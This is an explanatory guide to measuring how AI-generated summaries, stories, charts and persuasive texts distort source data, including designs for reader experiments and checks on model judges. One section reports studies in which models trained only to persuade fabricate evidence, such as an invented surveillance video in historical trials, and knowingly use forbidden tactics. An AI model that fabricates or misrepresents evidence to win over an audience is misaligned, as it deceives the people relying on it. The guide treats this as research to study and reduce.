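A composite character combines details from several people. The combination may be rare even when each detail is common. If 50% of the patients in a record smoke, 40% live alone and 30% have diabetes, and these traits are independent, only 6% have all three. Records often give only the separate percentages, which aren't enough to calculate the true share with all three. A composite can also imply a cause that isn't in the data. If one patient lost a job and another had a heart attack, a character who experiences both will seem to have had the heart attack because of losing the job.

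Using more characters doesn't necessarily make a story more accurate. If a story shows the drug saving one man but not another, it suggests that the drug works for half of the people who take it, even though the story may look balanced.

Invented people can also get into the source material. *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators* describes a workflow in which Gemini 2.5 Pro reads research papers and writes fictional letters from listeners, along with fables that illustrate the main principles. NotebookLM then turns the papers, letters and fables into a podcast. The podcast could match this source material exactly and still discuss a problem that no real person had. The tester should check the podcast against the papers alone, and check that listeners learn that the letters are fictional.

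### Why one case can outweigh the numbers

People give too much weight to single cases compared with base rates, meaning how common something is in the whole group. In *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980), Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett had people read a vivid article about a woman who had spent many years on welfare. Some learned that her long stay was typical, and others that most recipients left welfare much sooner. Both groups then viewed welfare recipients less favourably than people who hadn't read the article, and knowing that the woman was unusual made little difference.

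This is a problem for the typicality test, because it suggests that telling the audience the share may not be enough. However, *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, a meta-analysis by Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), found that anecdotes had more influence than statistics mainly when people were emotionally involved, for example when their own health was at risk. Most readers of a story about a heart drug are in that position.

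Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005), in *Reducing the Influence of Anecdotal Reasoning on People's Health Care Decisions*, gave people success rates for two heart treatments along with stories from patients. The stories had less influence when people also saw the rates as icons. It therefore seems sensible to show the 24, 55 and 921 as coloured icons beside Robert's story, rather than in a note at the end.

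### Measuring dramatized examples

None of the AI studies above measures how often a dramatized example distorts a quantity. They score how well the source supports the output in general, collect opinions or describe individual failures. A suitable study would start with at least 100 records, such as trials, surveys and crime statistics, each with a reference entry and a known share for every outcome. Researchers would give current models neutral instructions to turn each record into a plain summary, a podcast and a story about one person, and would repeat each task several times.

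Two people would then check every turn or scene without knowing which model had written it. They would record harmless inventions separately from changes to the key quantity, and note what share of the data each main character represents and whether the text states it. Comparing each story with the summary of the same record would show how much distortion the narrative form adds. With one story from each of 100 records, an observed distortion rate of 10% would be consistent with a true rate of about 5% to 18%, so ranking several good models would require more records.

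## Measuring how much a request to persuade adds

Suppose a hospital asks a model to summarize the report of the pravastatin trial plainly for its patients, and a drug company asks the model to use the same report to persuade those patients to take the drug. If the company's text wrongly says that pravastatin cuts deaths by 30%, the request to persuade may have caused the error, but the model might have made the same mistake in the hospital's summary. The tester has to produce both versions and compare them to find out.

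### The paired design

The tester gives the model each record several times, changing only the request:

| Request | Wording for the pravastatin trial |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "Summarize this trial for patients in about 100 words." |
| Persuade | "Using this trial, write about 100 words to persuade patients to take pravastatin." |
| Persuade, facts fixed | The request to persuade, plus "Do not change any fact in the trial report." |
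| Neutral, facts fixed | The neutral request, plus the same sentence |

The difference between "neutral" and "persuade" shows how much distortion the request adds. The difference between "persuade" and "persuade, facts fixed" shows how much of that distortion a simple instruction prevents. The last row is needed because the instruction can have an effect of its own, just as asking for accuracy led most of the older models to broaden scientific findings. Without that row, the tester could attribute a change to the request to persuade when the instruction caused it.

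The tester checks every version against the same reference entry and keeps the model, settings, audience and length the same. Length matters because a longer text has more claims that can be wrong. Even at the same length, a model asked to persuade may well include more claims, so the tester needs the error rate both per claim and per rendering.

Some of the records should have weak or disappointing results. The pravastatin trial has plenty of favorable findings that a model can use honestly in an advertisement, but a model is more likely to exaggerate when the drug did no better than placebo and there is almost nothing favorable to report. Asking for some texts that argue against the drug also helps show whether the errors change direction with the request.

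Anyone checking the texts will recognise an advertisement by its tone, even without a label. To reduce this problem, one person can restate the claims in plain words, and a second person who hasn't seen the texts can compare the restated claims with the reference entry.

#### Calculating the difference

Here are invented results for 100 records, in which 6 neutral summaries and 15 persuasive texts contained a distorted claim:

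| | Persuasive text distorted | Persuasive text correct |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral summary distorted | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral summary correct | 11 | 83 |

Added distortion = (11 − 2) ÷ 100 = 9 percentage points

The 87 records with the same result under both requests cancel out, so the estimate depends on the other 13. With 100 records, the 95% confidence interval in percentage points is approximately

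9 ± 1.96 × √(11 + 2 − (11 − 2)² ÷ 100) = 9 ± 6.8

The request therefore adds between 2 and 16 points. If the two requests had been tested on different records, the same rates would give a wider interval, from about 1 to 17 points. Pairing narrows the interval more when the same difficult records cause errors under both requests.

The tester should generate several versions from each record, average the results for each record, and then compare the averages. The averaging is needed because five versions of each of 100 records are not 500 independent results.

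### Prompting and training

Training a model to persuade changes the model itself, whereas a request to persuade affects only the answer to that request. In training, a developer rewards the model for messages that win over an audience and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make such messages more likely. The model may then distort its sources even when the prompt tells it to be truthful. A company that wants better sales copy has a reason to train a model this way.

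In the main studies of persuasion and accuracy, the model's task is always to persuade someone, and researchers vary the style of persuasion or the training. The results show what these changes add to a persuasive text. But because the studies don't include a neutral request for the same material, they don't show how much distortion comes from the request to persuade itself.

### Persuasive conversations with 19 models

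The largest of these studies is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In three experiments, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times. Most talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

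GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each one for accuracy. The average rating was 77 out of 100, and 81% of the claims scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for counting a claim as accurate. Two professional fact-checkers also rated 198 of the messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.84.

The most persuasive prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this prompt and 78% with the others.

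Training had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most change a person's mind, and sent that reply. For two open Llama models, this method raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

In the conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, they made an average of 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate. The error rate was about twice as high in the first group, but because those conversations also contained more claims, a person read roughly seven inaccurate claims in each instead of one.

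The drop in accuracy doesn't show that false claims are more persuasive. The fact-heavy prompt included a request for "NEW information that they are unlikely to be aware of" and for specific studies. Obscure facts are harder for a model to recall correctly and for a checker to confirm.

The models also had no source record, so the ratings measure whether claims were factual rather than faithful to a source. A model that has the pravastatin report in front of it doesn't need to recall the results, so its accuracy may fall less. But a request for "plenty of facts and figures" could lead it to add some that aren't in the report. If users are likely to ask for this, the tester should include it as another request.

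### Training on an audience's preferences

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did use source records. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts asked for persuasive or popular texts that stayed faithful to the source, so even the untrained models received a "persuade, facts fixed" request.

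GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The characters chose between two versions of each text, and the researchers then trained the models on the versions most of the audience preferred. In a method they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments.

GPT-4o checked texts about 1,024 new records for each task. It flagged a post or speech for "disinformation" if the text contained a number or other quantitative claim not explicitly in the source. It checked sales pitches for unfair or deceptive selling. The table shows the share of texts it flagged before training and after text feedback.

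| Text | Model | Before | After | Change in percentage points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% | +3.13 | +188.6% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% | −2.25 | −28.9% |
| Campaign speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% | +1.53 | +26.8% |
| Campaign speeches | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | +1.33 | +26.2% |
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.27% | +0.36 | +39.6% |
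| Sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% | +0.32 | +14.0% |

The paper's abstract reports the first row as "188.6% more disinformation". The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. That is a real deterioration, but 95% of the posts still passed. Llama's rate fell, which the abstract doesn't mention, but its posts had more problems than Qwen's both before and after training. Someone who compared only the relative changes would therefore choose the worse model.

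Averaging relative changes is even more misleading. For social media posts, El and Zou give an average increase of 71.1% across both models and both training methods, but the average rate rose only from 4.72% to 5.23%, an increase of 11%. The two figures differ because Qwen started from such a low rate that a few extra errors produced a very large percentage increase. A tester should report the rates before and after, just as a summary of the pravastatin trial should give both 7.9% and 5.5%.

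The effect also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a town. With this audience, the average relative increase was 18.0% for sales pitches, compared with 29.1% for the original audience. It was 9.2% for social media posts and zero for campaign speeches.

#### The death toll in Quetta

One of the news articles reported that a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, killed at least 78 people and injured 180. A post written after text feedback put the death toll at 80. Since the article said "at least", the true toll may well have reached 80, but the article doesn't support that number.

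The untrained model's post on the same bombing called the explosion deadly and said it had injured many people, but gave no figures, so it passed the check. It did so even though it left out the death toll, which is probably the most important number for a news reader. The check also has some of the weaknesses of a simple search for numbers, such as rejecting a correct calculation. The rates in the table are therefore better evidence about invented numbers than about distortion in general.

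#### The test with people

El and Zou tested whether training Llama on a simulated audience also made its sales pitches more appealing to people. They showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. Each pair had one pitch from before Llama was trained with text feedback and one from after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%.

The published significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, but each person made about 24 of them, and 19 people judged each pair. The p-value of 0.00016 therefore overstates the evidence. Counting five versions of each of 100 records as 500 independent results would be the same mistake.

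### Inventing evidence at the Old Bailey

Court records suit this test because they have a fixed list of evidence. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, used 1,221 criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and argued for conviction over three rounds. A larger model played a juror and estimated the probability of guilt after each round. In the harder version, the juror's estimate started at 10%.

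The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the training rewarded only persuasion, apart from a small bonus for using the right format:

reward = juror's final probability of guilt − starting probability

The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the juror's probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after 100 training steps. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the average rose from 37 to 86. Over the same steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they had to persuade someone to view a house or follow nutrition advice, tasks that were not part of their training.

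In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note and a "public-house surveillance video". Neither was in the evidence, and the video could not have existed because all the trials took place before 1914.

#### Fabrication and misrepresentation

Wei and colleagues count a claim as fabrication if it asserts a specific, checkable fact that appears nowhere in the evidence, and as misrepresentation if it changes something that does appear there. For example, if a witness saw a man of similar build near a shop, it is misrepresentation to say that the witness identified the defendant inside it. Drawing an aggressive conclusion from correctly stated evidence counts as neither.

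An advertisement for pravastatin would fabricate evidence if it cited a ten-year follow-up that never took place, and would misrepresent evidence if it called the 30% reduction in coronary events a reduction in deaths. The labels "unsupported" and "altered", used for claims in written summaries, reflect a similar distinction.

Counting fabrications and misrepresentations separately is useful because a program that looks for names and numbers missing from the record will catch many fabrications, but not a misrepresentation that reuses a real number. The researchers found that even a model judge was unreliable when they asked it only to find fabricated evidence. It did better when it had to list the evidence the prosecutor had used, the false claims, and any other unsupported remarks.

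#### Does the model recognise its own fabrications?

A model that invents a surveillance video might be lying, or it might have lost track of what is in the evidence. To find out which, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from three stages of training and asked the models whether each one was a fact of the case. They asked once outside the trial and once during it, when the judge interrupted and required a truthful answer.

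Fabrications from later in training were easier for a model from any given stage to recognise. But the models became worse at recognising fabrications as training went on, and were worse still when playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the false claims are hallucinations rather than deception. This is plausible, although a model trained to win might also keep arguing its case when the judge questions it. Either way, a tester shouldn't rely on a persuasive model to check its own text.

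#### What reduced the problem

The researchers tried several remedies and measured how often the prosecutor used 11 forbidden tactics. Four of these, including fabrication and misrepresentation, distort information. The other seven are coercive, such as telling the juror what probability to report.

Listing the permitted and forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced the use of forbidden ones by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training the models on examples of honest persuasion helped more at first. Both effects faded when the researchers then rewarded only persuasion. In some of their written reasoning, the models correctly mentioned the forbidden tactics just before using them.

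Adding a penalty to the reward worked better. The model lost 0.3 points for each forbidden tactic a judge found in its argument. Combined with the list of tactics and honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini, the penalty reduced forbidden tactics by 72.1% in the smaller model and 60.5% in the larger one. The models still became more persuasive, moving the juror's belief 31.0% and 48.5% further, but these gains were less than half of the roughly 76% and 132% produced by rewarding persuasion alone.

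Most of the reduction was in coercive tactics, while fabrication and the other distortions were harder to remove. This may be partly because the penalty counts each tactic once per case, so six fabricated claims are penalized no more than one. A fabrication also still improves the score if it raises the juror's probability by more than 30 points. Penalizing every fabricated claim might work better, but the researchers didn't try it.

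The same judge model set the penalties and measured the results, so the prosecutors could have learned to phrase false claims in ways it missed. Human annotators reviewed its decisions on 30 cases, including some argued by models trained with the penalty, and agreed with 95% of those decisions. That is reassuring, although the annotators saw the judge's answers before giving their own.

After being trained to detect fabrication, the models flagged almost every fabricated claim but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. Such a model might still be useful as a separate filter that removes false claims from a finished text.

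### Does persuasion require distortion?

The evidence doesn't support the idea that a text has to distort the facts to persuade anyone. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all their experiments, inaccurate claims had no clear link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

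A model can become more accurate without becoming less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations chosen for their persuasiveness. The share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points, and persuasion hardly changed. The study did not test training for accuracy.

A model can also persuade people of something true. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people in the US talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations reduced these misconceptions, even when the researchers had first told people that the model was biased against their party.

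El and Zou's test with people supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o flagged misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's sales pitches. At that rate, about one of the 49 pitches people saw would be flagged. Unless GPT-4o missed a great many cases, misrepresentation can't explain most of the preference for the trained model.

The Old Bailey cases provide the strongest evidence on the other side. Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the tactics most closely associated with a change in the juror's belief, although logical argument also did well. But the juror was told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, and there was no defence lawyer to object. This made inventing evidence unusually safe, whereas a patient who reads an advertisement can ask a doctor about it.

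Both studies that trained models on source records used small models and simulated audiences. Larger models may be better at finding honest arguments, or at distorting the record in ways that are harder to notice. The training results still show that rewarding only persuasion does nothing to discourage distortions that persuade the audience.

An honest advertisement for pravastatin is certainly possible:

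> In men aged 45 to 64 with high cholesterol, pravastatin lowered the five-year risk of a first coronary event from 7.9% to 5.5%. If 10,000 men like them took it for five years, about 240 would avoid a heart attack or death from heart disease.

The figure of 240 is meant to impress, but it follows from the two risks, which the reader can also see. A tester can confirm from the record that this text is faithful, but would need to test it with readers to find out whether it persuades as many people as "cuts your risk by 30%" and what they believe about the drug afterwards.

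## Measuring what readers take away

Under European Union guidance, a side effect is "common" if it affects between 1 and 10% of the people who take a medicine. A leaflet that calls a side effect with a 5% rate "common" is therefore correct. But when 120 patients taking statins saw the word "common", they estimated on average that the side effect would occur in 34.2% of people. When the equivalent number was shown instead, the average estimate was 8.1% (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*).

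People can also draw the right conclusion from a flawed chart. In *To Cut or Not To Cut?*, Long and Kay (2024) asked people for the difference between two bars, often on an axis that didn't start at zero. About half of the answers were exactly right, and cutting off the axis made little difference. Testers can only find out what people believe after reading something by asking them. A tester who checked only the leaflet and the chart might have passed the leaflet and failed the chart.

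### The experiment

The tester recruits people like the intended readers and assigns each of them at random to one of three versions:

- **The source record**, or the table or paragraph in it that contains the key quantity.
- **A plain rendering**, which the model made with a neutral request.
- **A persuasive rendering**, which it made from the same record with a request to persuade.

Random assignment is important because people who choose to read an advertisement for a drug may already think well of it. Each person should see only one version, since anyone who sees two can guess what the test is about.

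After reading, everyone answers the same questions about the key quantity. One group reads the source record, because people misunderstand original documents too. If that group makes the same errors as the group that read the summary, the summary hasn't added any.

### The BBC experiment

*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on a live BBC news story about research that linked eating mushrooms to a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia. For about a day in March 2019, some visitors to the BBC website read that roughly 9 in 100 people who ate more than two portions a week had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one. Others read only that mushrooms lowered the chances by 50%.

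A link at the end led to a survey, and the analysis covers 1,093 people. Among them, 189 who had read only the 50% figure had to estimate the two risks, and 313 who had read both risks had to recall them.

| Risk | True figure | Median estimate from "50%" | Median error from "50%" | Median error after reading both risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate few mushrooms | 19 in 100 | 17 in 100 | 11 | 0 |
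| Ate more mushrooms | 9 in 100 | 9 in 100 | 6 | 0 |

The median estimates from people who saw only "50%" imply a slightly smaller benefit than the real one (8 in 100 instead of 10), which complicates the usual warning that relative risks make an effect look bigger than it is. But 97% of these people gave a wrong answer. Farmer and colleagues think that high and low guesses cancelled out. Each reader decides what to eat based on their own guess, so a tester should report the typical size of the errors as well as the average answer.

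The comparison favours the version with both risks, since its readers only had to remember two numbers that the others had to guess. Sparing readers that guesswork is also the practical reason to give both risks. Doing so had no apparent drawback, because people rated the two versions as equally interesting and, overall, equally easy to understand.

The researchers warn that the readers chose to take part, had an average age of 52 and were unusually well educated. The study also covers only one story, about a fairly common condition. The researchers doubt that these readers would do as well with a risk of 1 in 10,000, or one that the public widely misjudges. The two groups may also have differed from the start despite the randomization, because the BBC showed the version with both risks by default and only people whose browser settings allowed it could get the other version.

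Even if people estimate the risks correctly on average, the wording can change what they decide. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well* describes a test in which 68% of family doctors said yes to medication described as halving the risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years. Only 18% of another group said yes when the same medication was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009) concluded in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* that counts of people, such as 55 in 1,000, are probably the best format for information about statins.

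### What to ask

For the pravastatin trial, the tester could ask four questions, each on its own screen:

1. How much difference does pravastatin make, from 0 (none) to 100 (a very large difference)?
2. Which people did the study include?
3. Out of 1,000 people like those in the study who do not take pravastatin, how many would have a first heart attack or die of heart disease within five years?
4. How many would if all 1,000 took pravastatin?

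The first question has no correct answer, so the tester can only compare the groups' answers. It comes first because working out the numbers may change people's impressions. In the BBC experiment, people who had read only the relative risk rated the story harder to understand if they first had to estimate the two risks.

The questions shouldn't reveal the answers. For example, the wording "people like those in the study" avoids revealing that the participants were all men. An empty box is better than multiple choice, because a reader may recognise the right number in a list without having understood it. The last two questions do reveal the five-year period, but without it the answers wouldn't be comparable.

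Asking for the two risks separately also avoids suggesting that the drug works. Of the 189 people who estimated the risks from "50%", 30 gave figures that implied mushrooms *increase* the risk. A question about "the reduction" would have hidden this mistake and been ambiguous. When Farmer and colleagues asked readers of the other version for the size of the reduction, the two most common answers, 10% (from subtracting 9 from 19) followed by 50%, both made sense.

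A question can also test what readers take from a vague claim without hinting that the claim may be wrong. *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people saw a chart whose caption called an investment "one of the best". They then estimated, from 0 to 100, where it ranked among all the investments in the data. The researchers had chosen an investment from the middle, so an answer of 85 would show the direction and size of the error.

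### An example with invented data

In this example, 600 readers take part, 200 in each group. The persuasive text says that pravastatin "cuts your risk by 30%" without giving either of the two risks. All the estimates are invented. The first three columns of numbers are averages per 1,000 people, and the last column is the share of readers whose answers imply a benefit between half and twice the true one.

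| Version | Events without the drug | Events with the drug | Events avoided | Readers roughly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | 85 | 60 | 25 | 70% |
| Plain summary | 90 | 64 | 26 | 66% |
| Persuasive text | 200 | 130 | 70 | 25% |
| True figures | 79 | 55 | 24 | |

Distortion from the persuasive text = 70 − 25 = 45 events per 1,000 people

Compared with readers of the source record, readers of the persuasive text think the drug prevents almost three times as many events. Their answers in the table imply a relative reduction of 35% (70 ÷ 200), close to the correct 30%, but they greatly overestimate the risk without the drug. They understood the sentence but lacked the baseline, so the remedy is to state the risk both with and without the drug.

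The tester also needs to know how precise the difference is. Suppose the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, is 40 for events avoided in the source group and 90 in the persuasive group. The 95% confidence interval is then

45 ± 1.96 × √(40² ÷ 200 + 90² ÷ 200) = 45 ± 14

The persuasive text clearly misleads people. If the standard deviation for the plain summary is also 40, its difference from the source record is 1 ± 8. The summary could therefore still make readers think that up to 9 more events are avoided than really are, which is more than a third of the true benefit. Ruling that out would take a larger sample.

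Medians are worth calculating too, because a few answers of "500" can pull up the mean. In the BBC experiment, the mean estimate for people who ate few mushrooms was 24 in 100, while the median was 17.

### Misreading or prior belief

The readers who put the risk without pravastatin at 200 in 1,000 may have believed that before they read anything. To check, the tester can add a fourth group that answers the questions without reading about the trial. If this group also says 200, the persuasive text failed to correct an existing error rather than creating one. Asking all readers for an estimate beforehand would avoid the need for a fourth group, but they would then know which number to look for.

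A second method is to present the same numbers in a neutral setting. *Mitigating Confirmation Bias through Hand-Drawing Videos* (2026) describes an experiment that showed bars of identical heights and colours in two scenarios, one that involved people's existing beliefs and one chosen to avoid them. For pravastatin, the neutral version could describe a coating that protects machine parts from rust. If people misjudge the benefit of both the drug and the coating, the presentation is probably at fault. If they misjudge only the drug's benefit, their beliefs about medicine are the more likely cause.

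The tester can also ask readers what the text reported and, separately, what they think is true. Someone who correctly recalls 5.5% has read the text correctly, even if they don't believe the figure.

### Words instead of numbers

Models often replace a number with a word to make a summary easier to read, and the research on medicine leaflets suggests this is risky. In the group of statin patients, the average estimate of a side effect's likelihood was 18.0% when it was described as "rare", compared with 2.1% for the equivalent number. Even 2.1% is far too high, since the EU uses "rare" for side effects in at most 1 in 1,000 people. In a survey of 1,003 English adults that Yang, Wang and colleagues also cite, 81.2% thought a "common" mild side effect occurs in more than 1 in 10 people, which is the EU's definition of "very common".

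Putting the word next to the number doesn't solve the problem. In a trial with 339 people, adding words to the numbers raised participants' estimates for every side effect of a cancer drug, but only four of the increases were statistically significant.

These errors make medicines look more dangerous than they are and may affect decisions. The meta-analysis *Words or numbers?* found that people who saw numbers were more satisfied with the information and more willing to take the medicine. An advertisement for pravastatin that called a side effect "common" could therefore put off patients who would take the drug if told the risk was 5%.

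The layout of the numbers also matters. In the experiment behind *Alternative package leaflets improve people’s understanding of drug side effects*, people had to say how many users get each of four side effects. Depending on the side effect, 0–11% answered correctly with a standard leaflet, compared with 68–76% with a simple table called a drug facts box.

### Truncated axes and other misleaders

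To test misleading charts, researchers usually show some people an accurate chart and others a distorted chart of the same data. An early example is *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (Pandey and colleagues, 2015), which tested four distorted charts with people recruited online. Ezera (2016), writing for the chart-software company Infogram, reports that 330 people took part and that the distortions caused large errors.

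Most charts come with text, so *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations* (O'Brien, 2017) tested whether accurate text protects readers from distorted charts. Each of three charts had the correct values printed on it and an accurate paragraph beside it. Half of the 256 participants saw distorted versions. On the next screen, participants judged how large a difference or change was. The truncated bar chart and an upside-down line chart still changed people's answers, but a bubble chart with exaggerated sizes had no clear effect.

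*How People Are Influenced by Deceptive Tactics in Everyday Charts and Graphs* (Lauer and O'Brien, 2020) tested bar, line, pie and bubble charts with 329 people. Distorted versions of all four misled them. Exaggerated titles made no difference, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding that people often take the main message from a title. But the topics were uncontroversial, and people answered a specific question about each chart. A title may have more influence when people describe the message in their own words.

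#### Reading the values and judging the difference

In the first experiment in *Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019), 40 people rated how different two values were, or how fast values were changing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Starting the axis at 25% instead of 0 raised the ratings by an average of 0.36 points. The effect was about the same for bar charts and line charts, although many guides are stricter about truncating bar charts.

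In another experiment, 25 people typed in the values of the first and last bars before rating the difference between them. Truncating the axis didn't make them overestimate the difference between the values, but they still rated it as larger. A tester who asked only for the numbers would have concluded that the charts were harmless, so tests also need to ask how large the difference seems.

This also helps explain why the people in Long and Kay's experiment read the differences so well. They had practised with feedback and were answering a precise question. When they compared percentage changes on charts where truncation made the smaller change look larger, their chance of a correct answer fell by about 12.5 percentage points. For example, profits might rise from 60 to 90 in April (50%) and from 50 to 70 in May (40%). On an axis that starts at 40, April's second bar is 2.5 times as tall as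 its first, but May's is three times as tall, so May seems to have grown faster.

Other misleading chart features can have much larger effects. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) cites human results from two tests with questions about charts. In the first test, people answered 80% of the questions correctly on ordinary charts and 39% on misleading ones. In the second, they answered 89% correctly on ordinary charts and 49% on misleading ones. (AI models did worse on both kinds of chart.) People in the second test got 16.1% right when a chart had two vertical axes, but 91.5% when it misused area. If these results hold more widely, a tester with little time should look for charts with two vertical axes before measuring icons.

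#### Whether warnings help

To show that an axis didn't start at zero, Correll and colleagues tried putting a visible break in the axis and bars, and tried fading the bars out at the bottom. Neither clearly reduced the exaggeration, but the analysis included only 31 people, so a small benefit is possible.

Teaching people about truncated axes doesn't stop them from being misled either. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of people judged differences as larger when the axis was truncated. Explaining the effect to people may have weakened it but didn't eliminate it. People who were better at reading graphs were no less susceptible. Without a warning, PhD students in quantitative fields were only slightly less susceptible than those in the humanities.

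A note saying "axis starts at 5%" therefore doesn't make the truncated pravastatin chart acceptable. The tester should have the chart redrawn with its axis starting at zero, which requires changing one line of the program.

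## Validating the judge and reporting a distortion rate

When a model judge flags 200 of 1,000 summaries, the true distortion rate may be higher or lower than 20%. Some of the 200 may be correct, and some of the other 800 may contain errors the judge missed. The tester needs to know how often the judge makes each mistake before reporting a rate.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of distorted renderings that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound renderings that it passes. Many studies instead report precision, the share of flagged renderings that are distorted, but precision also depends on how common distortions are. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 has a precision of 88% if half the renderings are distorted, but only 27% if one in twenty is.

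### Labelling by hand and planting errors

The tester first draws a random sample of renderings. Two people label each one against the reference entry without seeing the judge's decision, since anyone who sees it first may agree with it. A third person settles disagreements.

If the model being tested is good, this sample will contain few distortions. At a rate of 5%, 100 summaries contain about five, which is enough to estimate specificity but not sensitivity. The tester can get more by planting errors, which means copying renderings that both people judged sound and changing one thing in each copy. For the pravastatin trial, these changes would work:

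| Rendering | Planted error |
|---|---|
| Summary | The two groups' risks change places |
| Chart drawn by code | The vertical axis starts at 5% |
| Infographic with 200 figures per group | The pravastatin group has 8 red figures instead of 11 |
| Podcast | One host asks whether the drug halves the risk, and the other says "exactly" |
| Story | The doctor tells Robert that he will certainly have a heart attack without the drug |

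The set used to validate the judge should include omissions as well as wrong values, and as many errors that weaken the message as errors that strengthen it. It makes sense to count an error as caught only if the judge identifies that specific error, because it might reject a chart with a truncated axis only for its colours.

Suppose the judge catches 70 of 100 planted errors and wrongly flags 10 of 100 sound summaries. Its sensitivity is 0.70 and its specificity is 0.90, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.60 to 0.78 and 0.83 to 0.94. These figures apply only to summaries, so the tester has to repeat the exercise for charts, infographics, podcasts and stories, and for both persuasive and neutral texts.

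Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, because a person chose them and they may clash with the rest of the text. If the random sample contains real distortions, the tester should check whether the judge catches a similar share of those.

The choice of sample can also make a judge look worse than it is. Bao and colleagues deliberately built FaithBench, the 2025 test of hard cases, from summaries on which detectors disagreed, and most detectors were right only about half the time on it. The ten models that wrote the summaries and the detectors, which included GPT-4o, are no longer current. A tester should measure the judge on a random sample and keep a separate set of hard cases to see where it fails.

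### How well models judge charts

*Is this chart lying to me?* (Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues, 2025) introduces Misviz, the largest open test of this kind on real charts, built from 2,604 charts found online. About 69% have at least one of 12 misleaders, such as a truncated axis or a bar whose size doesn't match its label. Most of the rest came from a forum for well-made charts. Even annotators with PhDs agreed only moderately on which misleaders a chart contained (kappa 0.53), though they agreed better on whether a chart from the forum was free of them (0.78).

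*True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 2,336 social media posts with charts about COVID-19, half of them misleading. The table shows some results from both studies. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall (another name for sensitivity).

| Test | Judge | Misleading charts flagged | Sound charts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misviz | GPT-4.1 | 94% | 39% |
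| Misviz | o3 | 90% | 31% |
| COVID-19 posts | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 67% |
| COVID-19 posts | Gemma 3 | 99.7% | 99% |

All four judges catch most misleading charts but also raise many false alarms. Gemma 3 flags almost everything, so its decisions barely help distinguish misleading charts from accurate ones. A test with only misleading charts would hide this. When Blasilli and Angelini added a collection of 130 charts that were all misleading, Gemma 3 came first.

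GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-4.1, yet its results look worse. The main reason is probably that the second test is harder. Many of its misleading posts contain reasoning errors, such as choosing a convenient period, which a judge may not be able to detect from the picture. Misviz leaves out such errors, and its sound charts may be easy to recognise because they come from a forum for good design. The two tests therefore can't show whether models have improved.

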